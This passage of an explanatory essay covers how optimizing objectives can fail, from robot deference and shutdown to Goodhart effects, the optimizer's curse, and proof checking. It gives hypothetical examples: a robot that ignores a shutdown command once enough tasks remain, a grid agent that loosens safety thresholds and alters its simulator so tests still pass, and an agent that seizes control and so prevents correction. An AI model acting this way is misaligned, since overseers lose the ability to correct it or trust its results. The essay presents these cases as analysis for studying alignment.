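Forcing people to rank options they cannot compare may also make a machine less likely to defer to them. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, model this as a game between a human and a robot. The human sends the robot a record of her choices, which it uses to estimate her utility function and make a plan. The robot can carry out the plan, do nothing, or defer to her, in which case she either approves the plan or switches the robot off. The robot's payoff is her utility.

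Suppose a robot can either act on its plan or defer to a human, who makes the wrong decision one time in five, and that doing nothing is worth 0. If the robot is certain that its plan is worth 2, acting is worth 2 and deferring is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, so it acts without asking. Now suppose it gives the plan a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. Acting is still worth 2 on average, but deferring is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 10 = 4, because she would usually stop a bad plan. Benavoli and colleagues prove more generally that if the human makes mistakes, a robot will defer only if it is uncertain about her utility. In their 1,000 simulations of a robot learning from 30 error-prone choices, the robot never deferred when it kept only its single best estimate.

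Developers often train language models on people's choices between two answers, and usually those people cannot reply that the answers are incomparable. Benavoli and colleagues suppose that someone who must choose between incomparable options weighs her competing values a little differently each time. With the careers above, she might pick law when her weight on security is 0.52 and music when it is 0.48. She has made no mistake, but a robot that assumes she has a single utility function will treat the reversal as an error. If it is also certain of its estimate of that function, it will overrule her.

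Letting her say that she cannot compare the options removes this false evidence of error. If she makes no real errors, no other action is then better by every one of her competing values than deferring is. But this does not guarantee that the robot will defer, because acting immediately might be better by one of her values and worse by another.

### When no amount of one good outweighs another

Benavoli and colleagues also consider a robot that must shut down on command. Suppose obeying earns a bonus of 100, and each task the robot could finish by ignoring the command is worth 10. The robot obeys with five tasks left but ignores the command with eleven left, because 110 is more than 100. A larger bonus only raises the number of tasks needed before the robot disobeys. An infinite bonus makes the robot useless, because infinity plus 10 equals infinity plus 20, so it can no longer tell better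 work from worse.

Their solution scores each option with two numbers in order of priority. The robot compares obedience first and compares the value of the tasks only when obedience is tied, much as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when the first letters match. These utilities are non-Archimedean, which means that no amount of task value can outweigh a loss of obedience. They also violate the continuity axiom. If any chance of disobeying is worse than leaving every task undone, no gamble between finishing the tasks and disobeying can be exactly as good as obeying with the tasks undone. A single expected utility therefore cannot represent these preferences. If the number of tasks and the size of the risks have known limits, though, a single function can produce the same choices by giving obedience a large finite bonus.

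Absolute priorities are hard to apply when outcomes are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues point out that driving always carries some chance of killing someone, so a robot that puts "do not kill" first might refuse to drive out for coffee. They think obeying shutdown commands is better suited to absolute priority because the instruction is clear and people can prepare a safe fallback, such as a pilot who takes over when the autopilot stops. Even so, a robot that puts obedience first will consider the value of its tasks only when two options give it exactly the same chance of obeying. If it estimates those chances precisely enough, ties will be rare and the value of its tasks will hardly ever affect its choice.

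### Whether utility describes what people value

Some critics reject utility functions altogether as an account of human values. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers from 2016 to 2024 on aligning AI with human values. They found that 87 percent used utility maximization, explicitly or implicitly, and 79 percent neither defined nor described what they meant by values. Preferences stood in for values in 82 percent of the papers, and 91 percent did not identify a particular group whose values the system should follow. Smart and colleagues argue that researchers who adopt this framework commit themselves to viewing values as individual, static and all of one kind.

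This is good evidence that researchers rarely defend the premise. The 87 percent is less striking, though, because Smart and colleagues drew their sample from papers that cite four influential works, mostly about training models with human feedback, a method that has utility maximization built in. A utility function also doesn't have to treat all values as one kind. The city council's objective can combine several kinds, with weights that change from year to year, but it needs a definite rate of exchange between them. People may not have such a rate in the cases of the careers and the four worlds.

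### Values about how a result comes about

People care about how a result comes about as well as what it is. Sen points out that preferences can depend on the process of choice, including who chooses. Laufer and colleagues give the example of a regulatory fine, which officials set through complicated deliberation but an optimization model may reduce to a single dollar amount. A $5,000 fine after a fair hearing then looks the same as a $5,000 fine that a machine imposed. The model also assumes that somebody is entitled to choose the amount, so it leaves out the question of who should decide.

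The skeptic can reply by scoring whole histories instead of end results, which is how consequentializing deals with broken promises. Suppose a town is deciding between two parks. The objective assigns 10 to building the better park after residents vote for it, 8 to building the other park after they vote for it, and 6 to building the better park without asking. An agent maximizing this objective holds a vote. But it might word the ballot to make the better park win, so the designer also has to give a rigged vote a low score, say 5. The agent then does best by holding a fair vote and accepting the result.

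It is hard for someone else to give you the experience of having chosen for yourself. A delegate can offer you options, information and time. But if it decides you should be a musician and arranges everything so you agree, you have the career without having chosen it. To give you a real choice, the delegate has to leave the result up to you, even if it expects you to choose badly.

An agent that can predict your choice may be unable to avoid determining it. Suppose the delegate knows that you will pick whichever career it describes first, so any order it uses will determine your choice. If it starts with music because it thinks you would be happier as a musician, it has in effect chosen for you. If it tosses a coin to decide the order, it has not steered you, even though the conversation and your eventual career might be the same. The only difference is how the delegate chose the order. A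 description of the whole history can include that difference, so a function can state the value of not being steered. But to achieve that value, the delegate must not choose the order by working out which career would score higher.

### Standards of rightness and decision procedures

The delegate with the coin can best serve the objective by deciding the order without consulting it. Philosophers describe such cases by distinguishing a standard of rightness, which specifies what makes an act right, from a decision procedure, a method for deciding what to do. Eugene Bales drew this distinction in 1971 to defend act utilitarianism, the view that an act is right if no alternative would produce more wellbeing. Critics had objected that nobody can calculate the effects of every act. Bales replied that the theory is about what makes acts right, and that people may do more good by deciding without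 such calculations.

Peter Railton applied the distinction to personal relationships in 1984. A husband who comforts his wife only after checking that this is the most beneficial use of his evening will probably make her feel less loved, and so do worse by his own standard. Railton describes a better kind of consequentialist, who ordinarily acts out of affection but would change how he lives if he came to think it was doing more harm than good.

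A perfectly specified objective can be used to rank methods of deciding as well as outcomes, and "always work out which option scores highest" may not be the best method. Even if the best outcome is the one with the highest score, it doesn't follow that people should build an agent that searches for it. If another method leads to better results, then giving the agent the correct objective and telling it to maximize at every step would be a mistake by the standard of that objective.

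Choosing a different method creates other problems. A designer who tells the delegate to toss a coin may not have foreseen that one of the law firms is a fraud. Railton's husband is supposed to notice when his way of living does harm, which requires him to think about the standard at least sometimes, but if he thinks about it every evening, he is calculating again.

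## Extreme outcomes and nearly correct objectives

The council's timetable agent also depends on the objective being right for every timetable its search can reach. This matters less when people plan, because they would compare only a handful of timetables, most of them much like last year's. An objective that was wrong about a town with two bus stops would never mislead them. A program can compare millions of timetables, and the one with the highest score is often extreme.

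### Why maxima tend to lie at extremes

Say the council has 100 buses to divide between the town and the villages, and its objective gives 3 points for each town bus and 2 for each village bus. Moving a bus from the villages to the town always gains a point, so the highest-scoring division sends all 100 to the town. This objective is linear, meaning each extra bus in either place adds the same number of points however many are already there.

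The pattern holds when the council adds limits on fuel and drivers. If all the limits are linear too, the allowed plans form a region with flat sides and corners. From any plan inside the region, some small change raises the score, and repeating that change raises it at the same rate until the plan reaches a side. The council can then move along the side to a corner without lowering the score. So there is always a corner plan that scores at least as high as any other plan, and a corner plan typically uses up some resource completely or drops some service.

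With diminishing returns, the best division can lie between the extremes. If the town's score is 3 times the square root of its number of buses, and the villages' score is 2 times the square root of theirs, the best division is about 69 and 31. But the agent can only be relied on to find that division if its objective includes the diminishing returns. Suppose the council now runs 60 town buses and 40 village buses, measures what one more bus would add in each place, and gives the agent an objective that assumes those figures never change. An extra town bus is worth more, so the agent moves every bus to the town. As it does, the true score rises from 35.9 to 36.1, then falls to 30.

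### An agent that wants one pink car

Even a modest goal can lead to extreme means. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an encyclopedia-style article on AI safety, describes an agent whose utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. The agent can never be completely certain that it has succeeded, since the paint might peel or its camera might be faulty. A plan with a 0.9999 chance of success has a higher expected utility than one with a 0.999 chance. So although a second pink car adds no utility in itself, the agent paints a spare, buys a second camera and guards both cars. If each extra unit of energy makes success slightly more certain, the agent will use up all the energy it can reach.

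The skeptic replies that the objective left out a penalty for extra precautions. Suppose each round of precautions removes nine tenths of the remaining chance of failure, and the objective subtracts 0.001 per round. Raising the chance of success from 0.99 to 0.999 gains 0.009, which is more than the penalty. Raising it from 0.999 to 0.9999 gains only 0.0009, which is less than the penalty, so the agent stops.

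This reply is right, but it makes the objective much larger. A maximizer needs an objective that is right about nearly everything, even if its task is only to paint one car. The penalty for using resources has to cover everything the agent could use. If it covers paint and electricity but not the neighbor's car, the agent will paint the neighbor's car. A general penalty for side effects has a similar problem. Arbital notes that a maximizer would try to minimize measured side effects to the last decimal place, which could expose even a subtle flaw in the measure.

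### When a good proxy stops working

Suppose spreading x kilograms of fertilizer on a field adds x − x²/200 to the value of the harvest. A farmer who has never spread more than 10 kilograms uses x as a simpler proxy for the added value.

| Fertilizer, x | Proxy score | Correct value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 50 | 37.5 | 12.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 200 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
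| 400 | 400 | −400 | 800 |

Up to 10 kilograms, the proxy is off by at most 0.5, which the farmer could easily mistake for an effect of the weather. An agent that can spread at most 100 kilograms will spread all 100 and reach the best true value, 50. The proxy is too high by 50 at that point, but it still ranks amounts up to 100 kilograms correctly. An agent that can spread 400 kilograms will spread all 400, and the true value will be −400. With ε now at 800, the 2ε bound is no more useful than it was for the snake reward. This is a simple case of extremal Goodhart, because the farmer's evidence for the proxy comes only from amounts where the proxy works.

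An agent with the correct function spreads 100 kilograms whether it can spread 100, 400 or a million. Letting it consider more options cannot hurt, because the old best option is still among them. If B contains every option in A, then

max V over B ≥ max V over A

for any function V. With a proxy, the inequality still holds for the proxy's score, but the correct value can fall. (The agent also needs correct beliefs and a free search, which are separate premises.)

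An extreme result is a reason to check the objective, but it isn't harmful in itself. The campaign against smallpox reduced cases to zero, the most extreme result possible, and almost nobody thinks it should have stopped at a few thousand. The farmer should be suspicious of 400 kilograms because he has no evidence about such amounts.

### Options nobody thought of

The farmer knows that he could use more fertilizer, but designers often have not imagined the highest-scoring option. Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an example from 2009 in *Unforeseen maximum*. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed that an AI should maximize its gain in compressing its sensory data, which means finding ever shorter descriptions of the data. He expected this to lead to science and art.

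Yudkowsky replied that the AI could score higher by building a device that encrypts a monotonous stream of ones and zeros and later reveals the key. The data would look random until the key arrived, and would then compress to almost nothing. Schmidhuber had picked the best of the options he considered, but the AI would choose from all the options it could find.

Yudkowsky suggests that people miss such options because they look for plans that are both normal and good. Testing may miss them too. An AI might do science throughout its development because it cannot yet build the device, and switch once it can. The skeptic can correctly call this an ordinary misspecification, but her advice to fix the objective is hard to follow when the fault concerns an option nobody has thought of.

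### What happens to values the objective omits

Designers also leave out things they do care about, often because those things are hard to measure. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models the result. In the model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, so beyond a certain point one can rise only if another falls. The person gives a robot an objective that includes only some of them.

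If the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the objective ends at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could lower an omitted attribute without affecting its score, and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that counts toward the score.

Their main example is a system that recommends content online. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. In the case below, no attribute can fall below zero, and the objective counts only revenue and engagement, weighted equally.

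| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A possible start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Best possible | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |

The total could rise to 20 before falling to 14.1, so early results may look encouraging. The loss is limited here because the omitted attributes cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions under which the loss has no limit. Changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

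The result depends on the assumption that all the attributes compete for resources. In a real town, replacing cars with buses might both shorten journeys and clean the air, in which case omitting air quality from the objective would do no harm. One remedy in the model is for the robot to keep the omitted attributes exactly as they were. Every gain in the proxy is then a real gain, provided the objective weighs the other attributes correctly, but it is hard to keep attributes unchanged when nobody has listed them. Another remedy is for the person to revise the objective at regular intervals as the omitted attributes decline. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell agree with the skeptic that better optimization of a complete objective produces more value.

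### How much a designer would have to specify

If omissions do so much harm, designers might try to write longer objectives. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) calculate how much information a safe objective would need. In their model, before the agent has learned anything about its environment, the designer gives it a proxy objective that scores only outcomes. The agent then learns exactly how the environment works and maximizes the proxy.

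Simple or random behavior is safe in this model because doing great harm takes skill. Marklund and colleagues give the example of an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. If it acted at random, it would struggle even to get a code change accepted. A highly capable agent with an arbitrary objective would rearrange the world into something unrecognizable. Marklund and colleagues count a result as catastrophic if its value is below a threshold t, which lies between the values of these two outcomes.

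Let q be the average value of maximizing the best objective chosen with no knowledge of the designer's preferences, plus half its standard deviation. Let p be the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the possible environments, for whichever outcome is easiest to attain. To be safe, the proxy must contain at least this many bits of information about the designer's preferences:

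(1/p) × [t log₂(t/q) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − q))]

If t is 0.5 and q is 0.001, the bracketed term is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the designer has to supply at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. If p is a million times smaller, she needs about 500 terabytes.

The factor 1/p arises because the designer must describe many safe outcomes, since any single one will probably be unattainable. If each has a one in a billion chance of being attainable, she needs to list about a billion.

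The grid agent could also fail in a more ordinary way. Suppose it is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so it loosens the safety thresholds, then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. The company can correct either fault after noticing it, but Marklund and colleagues think there are too many possible faults to rule them all out in advance.

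Their theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one outcome is safe learns nothing about any other. But the values people place on outcomes are correlated. Someone who dreads a blackout on Monday, for example, will dread one on Tuesday. A second theorem allows for this by sorting outcomes into groups of equal value and replacing p with the chance of reaching some outcome in a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this chance may be just as small, but they assume that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable.

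That assumption is doubtful, because many outcomes fit the description "the grid keeps running" and a capable agent could probably reach one of them. If p for the easiest group were 0.5, the minimum in the example would drop from 4 billion bits to 8. Describing what the company wants would still take more than 8 bits, since the theorem gives only a minimum, but the theorem would no longer show that the task is impractical. The theorem also does not cover agents that keep learning about people's preferences while they act, as Russell's robot does. Marklund and colleagues show separately that an agent with limited capabilities can do some good with very little information.

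### Whether value is fragile

Yudkowsky has long claimed more generally that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by goals that inherit human morality in detail. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith recounts some of Yudkowsky's examples. In one, people who cannot get bored replay a single perfect experience forever. In another, the future is full of activity but nobody in it is conscious.

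Carlsmith restates the claim as an argument from extremal Goodhart. Once the search is wide enough, knowing that an outcome scores highest on a slightly wrong objective gives you no information about its true value. Its expected value is then about that of a random arrangement of matter, which is very little. Carlsmith does not consider the argument airtight, because it still needs an explanation of when and why the wrong objective diverges from the right one.

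In the fertilizer example, maximizing a wrong objective can give an almost perfect result or one worse than chance, depending on how the objective is wrong. An agent that maximizes x − x²/210, which has a slightly wrong coefficient, will spread 105 kilograms, no matter how much more it could spread. The true value of that is 49.9, almost the best possible. An agent that maximizes x, which leaves out the damage altogether, will spread as much as it can. If it can spread 400 kilograms, the true value is −400, much worse than the average of −67 from choosing an amount at random between 0 and 400.

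Katja Grace, who also writes about the risks of AI, makes a related objection, which Carlsmith reports. She points out that Yudkowsky's examples are unusual ways of being slightly wrong, because they remove an entire value, such as variety or consciousness. Giving variety a little too much weight might do no great harm. Yudkowsky sometimes suggests that the problem is more general, and that if you had an exact 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness, small changes to it would quickly destroy the value. But a small change to a description can greatly change what it describes, as when leaving the word "not" out of a contract reverses the meaning of a clause.

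Grace also doubts that mistakes have to be permanent. If AI systems gradually become part of society and people can still modify them, the outcome depends on whether people correct the systems faster than the systems gain influence.

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, thinks this debate conflates separate questions. Fragility is how sensitive the outcome is to a change in someone's goals, so it depends on the change and on what happens afterward. The same flawed objective might be disastrous in an all-powerful maximizer but much less harmful in a quantilizer. Turner defends a more literal reading of Yudkowsky's claim, which is that the future will not move toward what people value unless something steers it there. That may well be true, but it doesn't imply that every small error in an objective is disastrous.

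Carlsmith applies the fragility argument to human beings. Some of his friends would be content for people to have ideal experiences inside a simulation, an outcome Yudkowsky counts as losing everything. If small differences in values lead to disaster under extreme optimization, Yudkowsky and these friends should fear one another's ideal futures. Nobody could trust anyone else with great power, or even trust themselves after reading a book that changed their mind. Carlsmith does not accept this conclusion, and expects that a great many people would do far better than an AI with arbitrary goals. If he is right, some differences in values do not lead to disaster even under heavy optimization, and defenders of the fragility argument have to explain which ones do.

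### Power in the service of a correct objective

All of this is most worrying if a single agent controls everything, and even an agent with the right objective could have reason to seek that control. Tarsney finds at least some truth in the idea that power is useful for a very wide range of goals. He adds that this idea may not help much in predicting what an agent will do, because it is often impossible to tell which option gives the agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. The idea is more predictive for an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

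Seeking power to advance a correct objective is not a mistake by that objective's standard. If the owner values other people's freedom, the objective includes the loss of that freedom as a harm, and the agent takes control only when the benefits outweigh the harm. We accept similar behavior from a doctor who takes charge at the scene of an accident.

People have to decide whether to give an agent complete control without being sure that its objective is correct. Suppose you are 95 percent sure, and giving it control would be worth 10 if you are right and −1,000 if you are wrong. On average, agreeing is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −40.5, so refusing is better. The loss is so large because an agent in complete control can prevent anyone from correcting it. Even a correct objective reflects only what its owner wants, so if she cares nothing for her neighbors, they have good reason to resist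 an agent that pursues it.

### Proof checking as an exact objective

In a few domains, people can write an objective that stays correct however far the search goes. For example, mathematicians can write proofs in the programming language Lean, and a computer can check each step. Once someone has stated a theorem in Lean, a text can score 1 if it validly proves the theorem and 0 otherwise. The checker applies the same rules to ten lines as to ten million, so a wider search does not lead to options that it scores wrongly.

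AI systems pursued this objective very intensely in 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether smooth flow in three dimensions could "blow up", with speeds becoming infinite. In September an internal OpenAI system proved that it can, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The search used 10,000 AI agents, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). The agents took about 88 hours and produced about 130 billion tokens, which are short pieces of text, according to OpenAI figures quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Writing the proof in Lean and checking it took another 17 hours.

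More proofs followed in November. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) lists a proof by Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, made with heavy use of AI, that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up without any outside force. Alpöge also used an internal AI model to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture with consequences for prime numbers. That proof is enormous and exists only in Lean. No mathematician would have written it by hand, but its strangeness does not make it less valid.

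These searches could go to extremes safely because the domain is closed. The rules of logic define in advance what counts as a proof, and no event in the world can make a valid proof invalid. The agents produce only text, so computing power is almost the only thing they can use up that the score leaves out. The domain stays closed only as long as the agents cannot tamper with the checker. An agent that could would be like the grid agent that alters its simulator.

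A perfect proof checker can still be given the wrong theorem. OpenAI's proof of blow-up relies on a specially contrived outside force. *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, by the journalist Joseph Howlett, explains that the official statement of the problem, written in 2000, allows such a force, but most experts had been thinking about fluids without one. Three mathematicians soon proved that OpenAI's method could never work without such a force. The score for proofs was exact, but the official statement was a proxy for what the experts wanted to know, and adding a force was an unforeseen way to get the top score. Alpöge and Buckmaster's November proof then answered the experts' question.

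The check also covers only what is written in Lean. According to *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Hansen, 2026), OpenAI's Lean proof does not match the argument in its ordinary mathematical write-up, so the check does not show that the write-up is correct.

Mathematicians also want more from a proof than validity. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) argues that a Lean proof meets the logical standard exactly but may not give anyone the understanding that leads to further discoveries. Tao lists the November results by how well people have "digested" them, with the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis last. The objective of finding a valid proof omits understanding, just as the recommendation system's objective omits the community's well-being. But finding a valid proof does not reduce anyone's understanding, and mathematicians can study the proof afterward.

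The score also leaves out whether the searchers treated other mathematicians fairly, since Lean would accept the proof either way. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* (September 2026) reports that Buckmaster says OpenAI took up his approach after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge, and that OpenAI denies having seen that work.

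## Choosing by estimates that contain errors

A computer can score a proof exactly, but the council's agent has to estimate how many people will ride a bus that does not run yet. Suppose the council's objective is right for every timetable, and the agent's estimates are too high as often as they are too low. The agent still tends to pick a timetable whose estimate is too high, because overestimating a timetable makes the agent more likely to pick it. This would not happen if somebody had picked the timetable before seeing the estimates.

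### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Suppose two timetables are equally good, and each estimate independently has an even chance of being 1 too high or 1 too low. A quarter of the time, both estimates are too low. Otherwise at least one is too high, and the agent chooses a timetable whose estimate is too high. So the estimate for the chosen timetable is too high by 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.5 on average, though neither estimate is biased by itself.

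In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect and calculated its size for equally good options. They assumed that the errors follow a bell curve with a standard error, or typical size, of 1. On average, the best-looking of three options then falls short of its estimate by 0.85, the best-looking of ten by 1.54, and the best-looking of thirty by about 2. The shortfall grows because a larger set of options is more likely to include a large overestimate.

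The curse does not depend on the bell curve. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof. Let V be an option's estimate and μ its true value. Call the option that the agent picks a, and the truly best option b. Then

V(a) − μ(a) ≥ V(a) − μ(b) ≥ V(b) − μ(b)

The first step holds because b is truly at least as good as a, and the next holds because a has the highest estimate. The last expression averages zero because the estimate for b is unbiased. So the agent's disappointment, V(a) − μ(a), averages zero or more.

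The disappointment shrinks when some options really are better than others, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler originally reported. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, replaced figures that came from a faulty simulation. These are some of the corrected results for three options with evenly spaced true values:

| Gap between one option and the next | Average disappointment | Chance of picking the best |
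|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

An agent can be disappointed without having chosen badly. When the gap is 0, it loses nothing because the other options were no better. When the gap is 1, it picks a worse option 27 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for an agent choosing at random.

Errors that affect every option equally do not distort the comparison. An oil company comparing ways to develop a field may overestimate how much oil is there, but that error raises all the estimates together. If the two timetable estimates always erred in the same direction, the average disappointment would be zero.

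### Correcting the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which is what you believed about the options before analyzing them. Suppose the true values of timetables follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. (The variance is the average squared distance from the average.) If an estimate has standard error s, Bayes' rule gives

corrected value = estimate × 1/(1 + s²)

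The less reliable the estimate, the closer the corrected value is to 0.

| | Estimate | Standard error | Multiply by | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timetable A | 4 | 3 | 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Timetable B | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 | 1.2 |

An agent that goes by the raw estimates takes A, expects 4 and gets 0.4 on average. It would have done better with B.

The correction changes the ranking here because the errors differ in size. If every estimate had a standard error of 1, estimates of 3, 2 and 1 would become 1.5, 1 and 0.5, and the agent would pick the same timetable but expect less from it. The correction could still affect whether the council switches timetables at all. If the council knows that its present timetable is worth 2, it would switch based on the raw estimate of 3 but not based on the corrected value of 1.5.

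Even unbiased estimates need correcting. If estimates are unbiased, those for timetables truly worth 0 will average 0. But the agent needs to know how much timetables with an estimate of 4, for example, are truly worth on average. The corrected value is that average, so an agent that picks the timetable with the highest corrected value will not be disappointed on average, provided the prior is right.

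A commenter on the forum post *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* illustrates this with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is labeled 50, which is almost exact. The other nine each hold 45 coins, but the commenter labeled them by adding the difference between two random numbers to 45, which produced labels from 36 to 60. The box labeled 60 is therefore a worse choice than the box labeled 50.

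### Promised gains in refugee matching

Agencies that resettle refugees would like to send people where they are likely to find work. A program can learn from past placements to predict each refugee's chance of a job in each city, and then choose the assignment with the highest predicted employment. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, tested this method on simulated refugees whom no assignment could help. ("Winner's curse" is another name for the effect.)

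In the simulation, a refugee's chance of getting a job was the average of a personal score and a city score. Suppose two refugees have scores of 0.6 and 0.2, and two cities with one place each have scores of 0.5 and 0.3. One assignment gives the refugees chances of 0.55 and 0.25, and the other gives them 0.45 and 0.35. Both pairs add up to 0.8, so swapping the refugees cannot change the expected number of jobs.

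Bastani and colleagues trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees in 43 locations, then used them to assign 250 batches of 1,000 new refugees. A type of model that researchers had used on real refugee data predicted a gain in employment of about 60 percent from its assignments, but the true gain was zero. Two other types of model predicted smaller gains, which were just as illusory.

Bastani and colleagues searched ten years of *Management Science* to find out how common this kind of evaluation is. They found 55 papers that estimated a model from data, used it to optimize a decision and reported an improvement. Of these, 53 used a model to measure the improvement, and 35 of the 53 used the same model that was used to choose the decision. The gains in those papers may be real, but this method could have shown gains even if there were none.

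Researchers often defend such results by showing that the model is accurate on new data, or by evaluating the decision with another model trained on separate data. Neither is enough if the models share a mistake. In an example based on one of Bastani and colleagues' proofs, a drug's benefit rises steadily with the dose, reaches 100 at a dose of 0.99, then falls sharply to 0 at a dose of 1. A researcher with unlimited data fits a straight line through zero. The line is typically off by only about 6, but it predicts a benefit of 99.5 at a dose of 1, so the optimizer picks that dose and the patient gets no benefit. Another line fitted to new data would make the same prediction. As in extremal Goodhart, the optimizer has gone to an extreme, but here the objective of benefiting the patient is correct.

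Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) replied in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* with evidence from real refugees. An American agency had placed people almost at random, so some happened to go where the algorithm would have sent them. Bansak and colleagues weighted those people's actual results according to how likely each placement had been, which let them estimate the gain without relying on the model.

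In the original data, 33.7 percent of refugees found work. The model predicted a gain of 13.2 percentage points, while a check based on actual results estimated 14.2 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.4 to 28.8. In newer data, the model predicted 8.4 points and the check estimated 4.3, with an interval from −7.0 to 15.7. Another check, which combined actual results with the model's predictions, estimated gains of 10.8 and 8.6 points, with both intervals above zero.

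So matching probably helps these refugees, though how much is hard to tell. Bansak and colleagues suggest that their models may have avoided the curse by pulling extreme predictions toward the average, much as the Bayesian correction does.

### Optimized portfolios and equal shares

An investor who wants high returns and low risk can calculate the best mix of assets from the assets' average returns, how much those returns vary and how closely they move together. *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared 14 models for choosing a portfolio with putting an equal share of the money in each asset. Across seven datasets, none of the models was consistently better than equal shares.

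An earlier draft, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal's *1/N* (2006), shows how a small error can ruin the calculation. Suppose two assets both return 8 percent a year on average, are equally risky and almost always move together. The best mix is half of each. But if the investor estimates the return on one of them at 9 percent, the calculated best mix has 635 percent of her money in that asset. To fund the extra, she would have to borrow and sell units of the other asset worth 535 percent of her money.

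The draft's main test on real data used the previous ten years of returns to choose each month's portfolio. It measured performance by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by how much the return varies. For sectors of the American stock market, equal shares had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.19 and the standard optimized portfolio had 0.08. The best fixed mix, chosen with hindsight, would have reached 0.38, so optimizing could have helped a lot, but errors in the estimates more than outweighed this potential gain. DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that, with 25 assets, standard optimization would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat equal shares.

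Gelmini and Uberti (2024) repeated the comparison with data up to 2023 in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*. Again, no method beat equal shares in every dataset. Standard optimization had a Sharpe ratio of 0.42 against 0.19 for equal shares in one set of American portfolios, but 0.06 against 0.22 in another. Optimizing can beat equal shares, but an investor would have to know beforehand which kind of dataset she has.

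An investor who believes that the assets are alike, and trusts that belief much more than a few years of data, maximizes her expected utility by putting an equal share of her money in each. The study is therefore better evidence against trusting noisy estimates than against maximizing.

### Reinforcement learning with exact rewards

Agents that learn by collecting reward can fall for their own errors even when every reward is correct. In Q-learning, a common method, the agent keeps an estimate, Q, of the total future reward from each action in each situation. After acting, it moves that action's estimate toward

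reward + γ × (highest Q in the next situation)

where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high, and this formula passes the excess back to the action before.

The excess can build up. In a game that never gives any reward, the true value of every action is zero. If there are ten actions in every situation, and the estimates average b and keep independent errors with a standard error of 1, the highest of the ten will average b + 1.54. With γ at 0.99, b settles where b = 0.99 × (b + 1.54), so the agent expects about 152 points instead of zero. This would not affect the agent's choices if every action were equally overrated, but in practice some are overrated more than others.

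Sebastian Thrun and Anton Schwartz described this problem in 1993. In 2010 Hado van Hasselt proposed double Q-learning, which uses one set of estimates to pick the next action and another to score it. This removes the excess in the example because the errors are independent. The method would not help if both sets of estimates made the same mistake, as the two straight lines did with the drug.

An agent that learns only from records, unlike one that acts in the world, cannot try an action and discover that it has overrated it. A later method, conservative Q-learning, therefore lowers the estimates for actions that the records do not support. In *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025) recommend similar caution for decisions such as who should get which treatment. They prove that the policy most likely to show a statistically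 significant improvement stays close to the existing one. It changes people's treatment most where the expected gain is large and the results vary little. Moving further from the existing policy can raise the expected gain, but it makes the improvement harder to confirm.

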